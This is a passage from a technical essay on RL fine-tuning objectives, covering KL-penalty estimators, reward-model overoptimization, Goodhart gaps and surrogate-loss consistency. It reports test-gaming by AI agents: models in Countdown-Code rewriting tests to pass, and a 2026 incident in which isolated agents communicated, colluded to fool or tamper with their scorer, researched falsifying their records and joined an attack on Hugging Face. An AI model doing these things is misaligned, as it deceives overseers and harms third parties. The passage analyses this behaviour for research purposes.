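They dismiss this as a redescription that gives no reason for choosing such a reward. But the translation also works in the other direction. For any distribution $t$ that gives every answer some probability, the reward $\beta\log(t/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes $t$ the optimum of the penalized objective. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|t)$ is therefore always the same as maximizing some reward with a KL penalty. The gradients agree at every setting of the parameters, so no training run on this objective can provide evidence for one description over the other. Any evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how developers choose $\beta$ and when they stop training.

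People who regarded $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence would set $\beta$ according to how informative they thought the rewards were. In practice, teams choose the value that gives the best results, or drop the penalty to save memory. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view is currently of little help in choosing such settings. It is also hard to hold a belief about $\beta$, because its effect depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that for the optimum to answer correctly 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, $\beta$ has to be infinite.

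This counts against a literal Bayesian reading, but a target distribution can specify what the developers want instead of representing anyone's belief. Dymetman suggests choosing the share of correct answers first and working out $\beta$ from that. Developers who did so would be fitting a distribution in a straightforward sense.

Training also stops far short of the optimum $\pi^*$. If the reference model is right half the time and $\beta$ is 0.001, $\pi^*$ gives a wrong answer with probability about $e^{-1000}$. A model with 90% accuracy is still about 100 nats from it, and many teams would be happy to release that model. Fan notes that the equivalence concerns the target and doesn't imply that practical algorithms reach it. Reward maximizers don't reach the maximum either, so this objection doesn't favor the reward description. But the released model may lack properties of $\pi^*$, such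 as keeping correct answers in their original proportions.

The reward description fits the recipes without a penalty more clearly. With $\beta = 0$ and checkable answers, every distribution over correct answers is optimal, so the objective doesn't single out one as a target. The trained model does stay fairly close to the reference model, but that is because training starts there and ends after a limited number of steps, not because of the objective.

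These recipes don't settle the question for RLHF itself, where the reward comes from a learned model and the penalty also limits how far training can exploit that model's errors. DAPO makes a similar distinction, accepting that RLHF should keep a model near its starting point and rejecting the restriction only for long reasoning.

The distribution description is still useful for designing rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues used it to find a way to make every good answer equally likely, which is to add $\beta$ times the difference in log reference probability to the reward of the rarer ones. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rarer one needs an extra $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both about equally often. Someone thinking only about maximizing reward would have had little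 reason to give one correct answer a higher reward than another.

### When the code computes a different penalty

Both descriptions assume that the program follows the gradient of the stated objective, and popular programs often don't. Nobody can add up the KL divergence over all possible answers, so the code estimates it from answers that the model has sampled. The simplest estimate, often called K1, is

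$$\mathrm{K1} = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Its average over the model's answers is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It would seem natural to add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the resulting gradient is zero on average. The reference model doesn't change during training, so only $\log\pi(y)$ has a gradient, and

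$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The software treats the sampled answers as fixed, but changing the parameters also changes which answers the model samples. For K1, that neglected effect is the entire gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

A program can get this right by subtracting $\beta$ times K1 from the reward and treating the result as a constant, as the policy gradient does with any reward.

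Another common estimate, K3, adds a term that averages zero and makes the estimate less noisy:

$$\mathrm{K3} = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

When the software differentiates K3 as a loss, the logarithm again contributes nothing on average. The new term contributes

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)^2}\,\nabla\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$$

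This is the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental, because the whole penalty now comes from a term added only to reduce noise. They found this kind of loss in the published description of GRPO and in widely used libraries such as TRL.

Two answers are enough to see the differences. Suppose the model gives the first answer a probability of $p = 0.8$ and the reference model gives it 0.5. The true divergence has a slope of $\log 4 = 1.39$ in $p$, so a correct penalty pushes $p$ down toward 0.5. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained language models with both estimates in both places:

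| Estimate | Average slope in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | Collapsed |

With K3 in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. K3 is never negative, and in this example it is 0.10 for the first answer and 0.58 for the second, which the model already gives too rarely. Penalizing K3 makes the second answer rarer still. Tang and Munos also found that half the square of K1, unlike K3, is wrong on average as an estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient when differentiated as a loss.

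The version of GRPO with K3 in the loss therefore has a different optimum. If we treat each answer as a single choice, the implied objective is expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, and its optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the prompt with three answers and $\beta = 1$, this gives 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45. The likeliest answer is now the third, whereas under the stated objective it was the second.

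With the penalty reversed, the objective is still a reward minus a penalty, but it no longer equals a constant minus a KL divergence to its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, its gradient isn't that of $\mathrm{KL}(h\|\pi)$ for any fixed target $h$ either. In a later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) called RLHF a special case of distribution matching. That is true of the objective in the papers, but not of programs that use this code. Maximizing any objective with a single best policy reduces the distance to that policy, if distance is measured by the shortfall in the objective, so describing the program this way explains nothing about this objective in particular.

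Implementations usually compute the penalty separately for each token in an answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that such a loss ignores how the choice of one token affects the penalties on later ones. According to Tang and Munos, K3 used this way doesn't produce even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

How much this matters depends on how far the model moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. With K1 in the loss, there was effectively no penalty, and the model ended up further from the reference for the same reward. The correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar results, probably because the divergence is nearly the same in both directions when the distributions are close. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose distribution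 was much further from its own. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

Shah and colleagues found larger differences in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and compared the two stable versions at $\beta = 0.05$. Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute these gains to the unbiased gradient.

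The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. The same $\beta$ doesn't restrain the model equally in the two versions, as the slopes of 1.39 and 1.88 in the example show. In these experiments, a smaller $\beta$ gave better results with both. A fairer test would tune $\beta$ separately for each version, or compare models that had moved equally far from the reference.

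## Learned reward models: surrogate gaps and Goodhart gaps

A program that computes its KL penalty correctly still trains on a reward model's scores, which can be wrong. A language model can therefore disappoint its users either because training stopped short of the highest-scoring policy or because that policy is itself bad.

We can tell a surrogate gap from a Goodhart gap by asking whether the shortfall would disappear if the program minimized its loss perfectly, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. The shortfall would disappear for a spam filter that trains on cross-entropy and is judged by its error rate, because cross-entropy is Bayes consistent. If a language model's reward model overrates long answers, the shortfall would remain, and further training would make the answers even longer.

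### One total, two terms

Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of a policy's answers according to the intended goal, and $V^*$ the highest possible value. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi_M$ the policy that does best on the target metric, which in RLHF is the reward model's average score. Then

$$V^* - V(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{V^* - V(\pi_M)}_{\text{Goodhart gap}} + \underbrace{V(\pi_M) - V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{surrogate gap}}$$

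The surrogate gap here is in units of the intended goal, so it can be negative. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| True value | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability after some training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The trained policy has an average true value of 1.5, which is 0.5 below the best possible. The policy with the highest score always gives answer C, which has a true value of zero. The Goodhart gap is therefore 2 and the surrogate gap is $-1.5$. If training continues until the model always gives answer C, the surrogate gap rises to zero and the total shortfall rises from 0.5 to 2. With an accurate reward model, the same policy would have a Goodhart gap of zero and a surrogate gap of 0.5, and more training would help.

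The test alone is not enough when the loss is inconsistent. A model trained perfectly with word-by-word cross-entropy can still return the wrong sequence of tags, so a shortfall remains in the test even though the target was not a bad choice. The formula still classifies this shortfall as a surrogate gap, because it compares the trained model with the best model for the target metric.

### The point where true reward turns down

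Tracking true value during training would take more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and recorded the gold score throughout.

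They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. In both best-of-$N$ sampling and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For best-of-$N$, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which lets us convert the peak into a number of samples. If we invent the values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score peaks at 2.8 nats, or about 43 samples, and returns to its starting value at 11.1 nats, or about 180,000 samples.

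Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

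Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early, by limiting how far the policy moved. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to $d$, the RL formula implies that $k$ rounds of retraining add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Each further round adds less, which agrees with the diminishing returns reported in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

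Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so it is less certain what exact shape the decline takes than that it occurs.

### Measurements on newer models

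Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$N$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy but significantly worse for the two larger ones.

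They explain the pattern with a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any other answer to the average. If a share $p$ of answers suits a given prompt, the most anyone can hope for is the best of about $2pM$ draws. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ faces a second limit, and together they bound the gain in true reward:

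$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 5.2 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises this limit by 2.6%, and raising it by one standard deviation would take about 86 million comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference model gains little and risks over-optimization.

The experiments fit the theory better than expected, given that the gold scores weren't exactly normal. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

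Actual training runs show the divergence too. In some runs in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward rose while a measure based on a separate check of correctness steadily worsened, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run was successful. In several settings, answers whose reward had improved were more likely to exploit the reward than answers as a whole.

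### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the connection between a proxy and a goal.

The *regressional* effect occurs whenever the proxy is the true value plus noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for positive noise. If the true value and the noise are normal, independent and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. With normal noise, this effect can't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues found, because the expected true value always rises with the score, though more slowly.

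They attribute the downturn mainly to the *extremal* effect, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favoring length far past the point where it helps readers.

Errors among the best answers do the most harm, as *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves for policies with a KL penalty. To see why in best-of-$N$ sampling, suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly except that it reverses the order within the best tenth. With 25 samples, the chosen answer is on average at about the 93rd percentile of true quality. With 1,000 samples, about 100 come from the best tenth and the reward model picks the worst of these, so average quality falls to the 90th percentile. Reversing the worst tenth instead would make almost no difference, because the reward model would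 choose from that tenth only if every sample fell there.

The *causal* effect occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, padding an answer doesn't make it more informative, even though informative answers tend to be long. The *adversarial* effect requires another agent with different goals to manipulate the metric. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to do this, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

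### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this limits the damage from reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. They write the reward as the true value plus an error, and call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

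Consider a policy that copies the reference model, except that it gives answers with a reward above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$. If the reference model gives such answers a probability of $q$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,q}$$

If $q = 1/t^2$, a heavy tail, the divergence is $(c/t)\log(ct)$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. With $c = 10$ and $t$ equal to one million, the policy changes only one answer in 100,000. Its average reward rises by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.00016 nats. If the error produces these rewards and the true value is light-tailed, users are no better off than with the reference model. With normally distributed rewards, $q$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$ and the divergence is about $ct/2$, so more extreme rewards require a larger divergence.

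*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome for some heavy tails. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true values.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

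The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a tiny KL divergence exist, but training may not find them, and capping the reward rules them out. The favorable theorem is also hard to apply, because it assumes that errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors don't seem to be. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on the longest answers, which may also be the worst.

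### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that are safe no matter how one optimizes them. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if changing the policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score than another set never has a lower true score.

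This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first has the higher proxy score (1 against 0.9) but the lower true score (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which means roughly that one can adjust all the action probabilities slightly in any direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions agree on every comparison or one is constant, some small step increases one and decreases the other. Considering only policies close to the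 best on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

With finitely many policies, safe and informative proxies usually exist. The original theorem required only that at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts, the expected number of times each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, so any safe and informative proxy must rank them as the true reward does.

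Hackability is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the term "reward hacking" only when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the true reward starts falling at 2.8 nats, but hacking in this sense begins only at 11.1 nats. Someone who knows roughly how far the proxy can differ from the true reward could stop optimizing before any decline is possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives such a stopping rule, but notes that it can sacrifice true reward, since further optimization would have kept increasing the reward under most of the reward functions still considered possible.

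### Agents that investigated their scorer

A case from 2026 comes close to the adversarial effect. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, and an automated scorer decided whether each agent had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them worked together on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended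 to release.

An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so an agent that is better at getting a passing score behaves worse by the standard of the intended goal. However, the agents were being tested rather than trained, so we can't tell from the incident which training rewards, if any, led to this behavior.

In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they did extensive research on falsifying their own records. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The theories above compare the intended goal with a formally defined proxy, but understanding this case also requires knowing what the agents believed the proxy to be.

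The ability to predict a scorer also seems to matter in simpler settings. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that showed a measurable ability to model the evaluator.

### Cases on the border

A suite of unit tests runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. Unlimited tests would close the gap between passing the tests and being correct, so this gap resembles the difference between a training sample and the population. But if the model that writes the program can also edit the tests, adding more tests doesn't help.

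In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task of this second kind. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also rewrite the problem or the tests. They trained eight models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the tests and, to a small degree, for formatting. Two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and applied the same reinforcement learning. After this, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of problems.

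A model that solves every problem honestly and a model that always rewrites the tests both get a perfect score, but the Goodhart gap is zero for the first and as large as possible for the second. Whether training leads toward the first or the second depends on the starting model, and about one dishonest example in 80 was enough to change the outcome.

More optimization can widen a surrogate gap, so a fall in the score users care about is not proof of a Goodhart gap. Training on pass@1 when users care about pass@$N$ looks like a surrogate gap, because a model that answers every question correctly is best on both. In the earlier example with common and rare routes, a model that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart maximizes pass@1 by always choosing the common route, which lowers its pass@8 to 90%. A larger model might learn to recognize the two kinds of graph, and the conflict would disappear.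 If nothing in the question indicated the right route, no model could tell the graphs apart, and pass@1 would be a flawed proxy for pass@8.

Whether a learned reward model's shortfall is a Goodhart gap or a surrogate gap depends on what is held fixed. If the reward model is fixed, perfect optimization of the policy exposes all its errors, and the shortfall is a Goodhart gap. But the reward model's training loss is a surrogate for ranking answers correctly. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a proxy with unlimited data and capacity would have ranked answers exactly as the gold model did. Best-of-$N$ sampling would then have chosen the same answers with either model, and the downturn would have disappeared. So when the procedure is taken to include training the reward model, the best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models measure a surrogate gap.

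At any realistic amount of data, the gap still behaves like a Goodhart gap. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error in the reward model guarantees a policy close to the best one. But for any fixed test error, a policy optimized against the reward model can still be far from the best, mainly because optimization shifts the answers away from those used to measure the error. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found suggests that fixing this by collecting more comparisons would be expensive.

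With human labels, part of the shortfall would remain even then. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted, and that their experiment can't capture this because it defines the gold model's scores as the true reward. A perfect reward model trained on such choices would reproduce the mistake, and a policy that maximized its score would learn to give answers that look right.

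## Does Bayes consistency make the target the objective?

An engineer who trains a spam filter on cross-entropy and a colleague who judges it by its error rate can disagree about whether training succeeded. Bayes consistency offers an argument for the colleague's view that accuracy was the objective all along:

1. A training process has a target as its objective if succeeding at what it computes guarantees succeeding at the target.
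2. If a surrogate loss is Bayes consistent for a target, succeeding at the surrogate guarantees succeeding at the target.
3. Cross-entropy is Bayes consistent for the error rate.
4. Therefore, training on cross-entropy has accuracy as its objective.

The third premise is a theorem, and the second is roughly the definition of consistency. The first is a philosophical claim, though some technical writing comes close to making it. In *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) write that consistency shows that minimizing a surrogate is "the right problem to solve".

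### A guarantee in one direction

A classifier can be as accurate as possible without minimizing cross-entropy. Suppose every input has the label $+1$ with probability 0.7. A model that always assigns $+1$ a probability of 0.51 makes as few mistakes as possible, but its expected cross-entropy is 0.685 nats, above the minimum of 0.611. Gradient descent on cross-entropy will keep changing this model even though no change can make it more accurate.

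This doesn't contradict the first premise, which requires only a one-way guarantee, but it makes the premise hard to believe. Finishing a marathon guarantees having run ten kilometres, but a runner whose objective was ten kilometres would stop there. Similarly, accuracy can't explain why training moves the stated probability from 0.51 to 0.7.

Requiring the guarantee to hold in both directions would be too strict, because the hinge loss would also fail. A score of 0.5 gives the right label but doesn't minimize the hinge loss.

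### One loss, many targets

Cross-entropy is also consistent for every cost-weighted error, because the true probabilities determine the best decision for any weighting. If consistency made the target the objective, a single training run would have all these targets as objectives.

A defender can reply that the decision rule is part of the process too. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) defines consistency for a surrogate loss paired with a *link*, which turns the model's output into a prediction. Cross-entropy with a threshold of 0.5 is consistent for the error rate. With a threshold of 0.999, it is consistent for the weighted error that counts a lost letter as 999 mistakes. But a user can move the threshold a year after training ends, and it would be strange if this changed what the training had been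 for.

Even with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the guarantee covers targets other than accuracy. If mistakes on long messages count double, for example, the best decision on each message stays the same, and the excess weighted error is at most twice the excess error.

For language models, the link is the *decoder*, the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that A has three equally likely continuations while B has one. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces a text that starts with A and has probability 0.2, but the most likely text starts with B and has probability 0.4. Sampling each token according to the model's probabilities produces each text with the probability the model gives it.

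Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that random sampling is consistent for imitating the distribution of the text. If the target is to get a whole sequence right, no polynomial-time decoder is optimal for every distribution, even with perfect next-token probabilities. In their worst case, a decoder needs about as many queries as there are possible sequences, which is around $10^{47}$ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So the same parameters can have a guarantee for one target and no practical guarantee for another, depending on a choice made after training.

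### Consistency within a model class

The second premise also requires that the model can be any function and that training minimizes the expected loss exactly. A natural fix is $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, which compares a model only with the best model in its own class.

Restricting the model class can change whether a loss is consistent. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, recall that cross-entropy is no longer consistent when the model must be linear. Crammer and Singer's multiclass hinge loss, which is inconsistent over all functions, is consistent within a restricted class if some model in that class makes no errors.

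They also construct an example in which the restriction cures the promiscuity. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_1$ is normal with mean $y x_2$ and standard deviation $x_2$. If a false positive costs $\alpha$ and a false negative costs $1-\alpha$, the best decision is $+1$ when

$$x_1 \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) x_2$$

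This boundary is a straight line whose slope depends on the costs. But because the distribution is symmetric, the linear model that minimizes cross-entropy uses only $x_1$. Its boundary is therefore vertical, and changing the threshold only shifts it left or right. For $\alpha = 0.5$ the best boundary is also vertical, and the model is as accurate as possible. For $\alpha = 0.9$ the best boundary is $x_1 = 1.10\,x_2$, and even the best vertical line has an average cost about 17% higher.

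In this example, cross-entropy does favor accuracy over the other targets. However, if an engineer gives the model $x_1/x_2$ as an extra input, it can represent the true probabilities, and every cost-weighted error becomes an objective again. Under the repaired criterion, the objective therefore depends on the model's inputs, even when the loss and the labels stay the same. It also depends on the data, since on other distributions a linear model trained on cross-entropy doesn't reach the best accuracy either.

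$\mathcal{H}$-consistency still assumes near-exact minimization. Struminsky and colleagues note that when the number of possible predictions is large, as in tagging a sentence, a consistent surrogate can require an intractable number of steps to reduce the target loss.

### A sequence of surrogates

The argument doesn't support the targets that designers name for PPO and DPO. In the two-action example, many policies maximize PPO's clipped objective in the first round without maximizing expected return. For DPO, Mohri and Zhong proved that with certain restricted model classes, a small excess loss guarantees nothing about the ranking of answers. The first premise states only a sufficient condition, so these failures don't prove that the targets aren't objectives. But a criterion for shared objectives has to cover such cases, and it seems wrong to deny that PPO is for earning reward.

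PPO has a good reply, because it never minimizes one fixed loss. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, rewrite the clipped objective at a state $s$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\max\big\{0,\ (\rho - \mathrm{clip}(\rho))\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big\}\Big]$$

The first term is the new policy's average advantage. The second term, which they call the *drift*, is never negative, and its value and gradient are both zero at the old policy. In the two-action example, moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 gives an average advantage of 0.2 and a drift of 0.1, so the clipped objective is 0.1. They prove that if every round maximizes an objective of this form exactly, the return never falls and converges to the highest possible value.

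This keeps expected return as PPO's target, but it assumes exact advantages and an exact maximization over all policies in every round. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) attributes the shortage of convergence results for PPO to clipping, surrogate bias and data reuse. Results closer to practice need other assumptions. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes that the probability of every relevant action never falls below a fixed positive minimum, which excludes the best policy in the two-action example.

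A loss's consistency with its target may matter little if the loss is hard to optimize. Training directly on expected reward makes the loss trivially consistent with the target. Yet *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the initial model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and gradient ascent with exact gradients still needs exponentially many steps (in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$) to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer first falls so low that the gradient almost vanishes.

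The paper's remedy is to maximize reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the latest policy, and then to repeat this with the new policy as the reference. If the program solves each round exactly, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log C}{\eta T}$$

where $C$ is the average number of samples that the initial model needs to produce a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $\eta = 1$, 180 rounds bring the expected reward within 0.01 of the maximum. No single round has the best policy as its optimum, because each one leaves some probability on worse answers. A sequence of inconsistent objectives can thus reach a target quickly when the consistent one takes exponentially long.

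DPO can't use this reply in its standard form, since it minimizes one fixed loss on a fixed set of comparisons.

### A measured range

A defender could also drop the guarantee and require only that lower loss go with better scores over the range of training measured so far. This weaker requirement suits next-token loss, whose minimum nobody expects to reach. The relationship holds well for average error on suitably chosen tasks, but Lourie and colleagues found that it does not hold for most individual tasks.

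In a theoretical counterpart, Struminsky and colleagues analyse surrogates that are consistent only up to a level, so a surrogate can share the target's objective to a greater or lesser degree.

The problem with relying on correlation is that correlations are easy to find. Over the same training runs, the electricity bill also rises with the scores, but a high bill is not an objective. We could exclude it by pointing out that developers chose the loss to raise the scores and would rather pay less for electricity. But then the developers' reasons identify the objective, and the correlation is only evidence that they chose the loss well.

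Bayes consistency gives someone who already wants accuracy, and has a flexible model and plenty of data, a good reason to train on cross-entropy. It doesn't show that this person wants accuracy rather than one of the other targets for which cross-entropy is consistent.

### The function that the update ascends

Under one rival criterion, the objective is whatever function the expected update ascends, called the implied objective. Davis and Recht use "objective" in this sense when they derive the arcsine function for GRPO. A gradient determines its function up to a constant, so the criterion doesn't admit many different objectives.

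However, an algorithm's updates may not follow the gradient of any function. Many reinforcement-learning programs discount a reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The gradient of the discounted return also multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) found that all eight popular algorithms they reviewed, including PPO, omit this factor.

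In their counterexample, an agent earns a reward of 1 by taking the right action twice in a row, with probabilities $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$. Without the factor, the average update is

$$F = \big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\ \ \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big)$$

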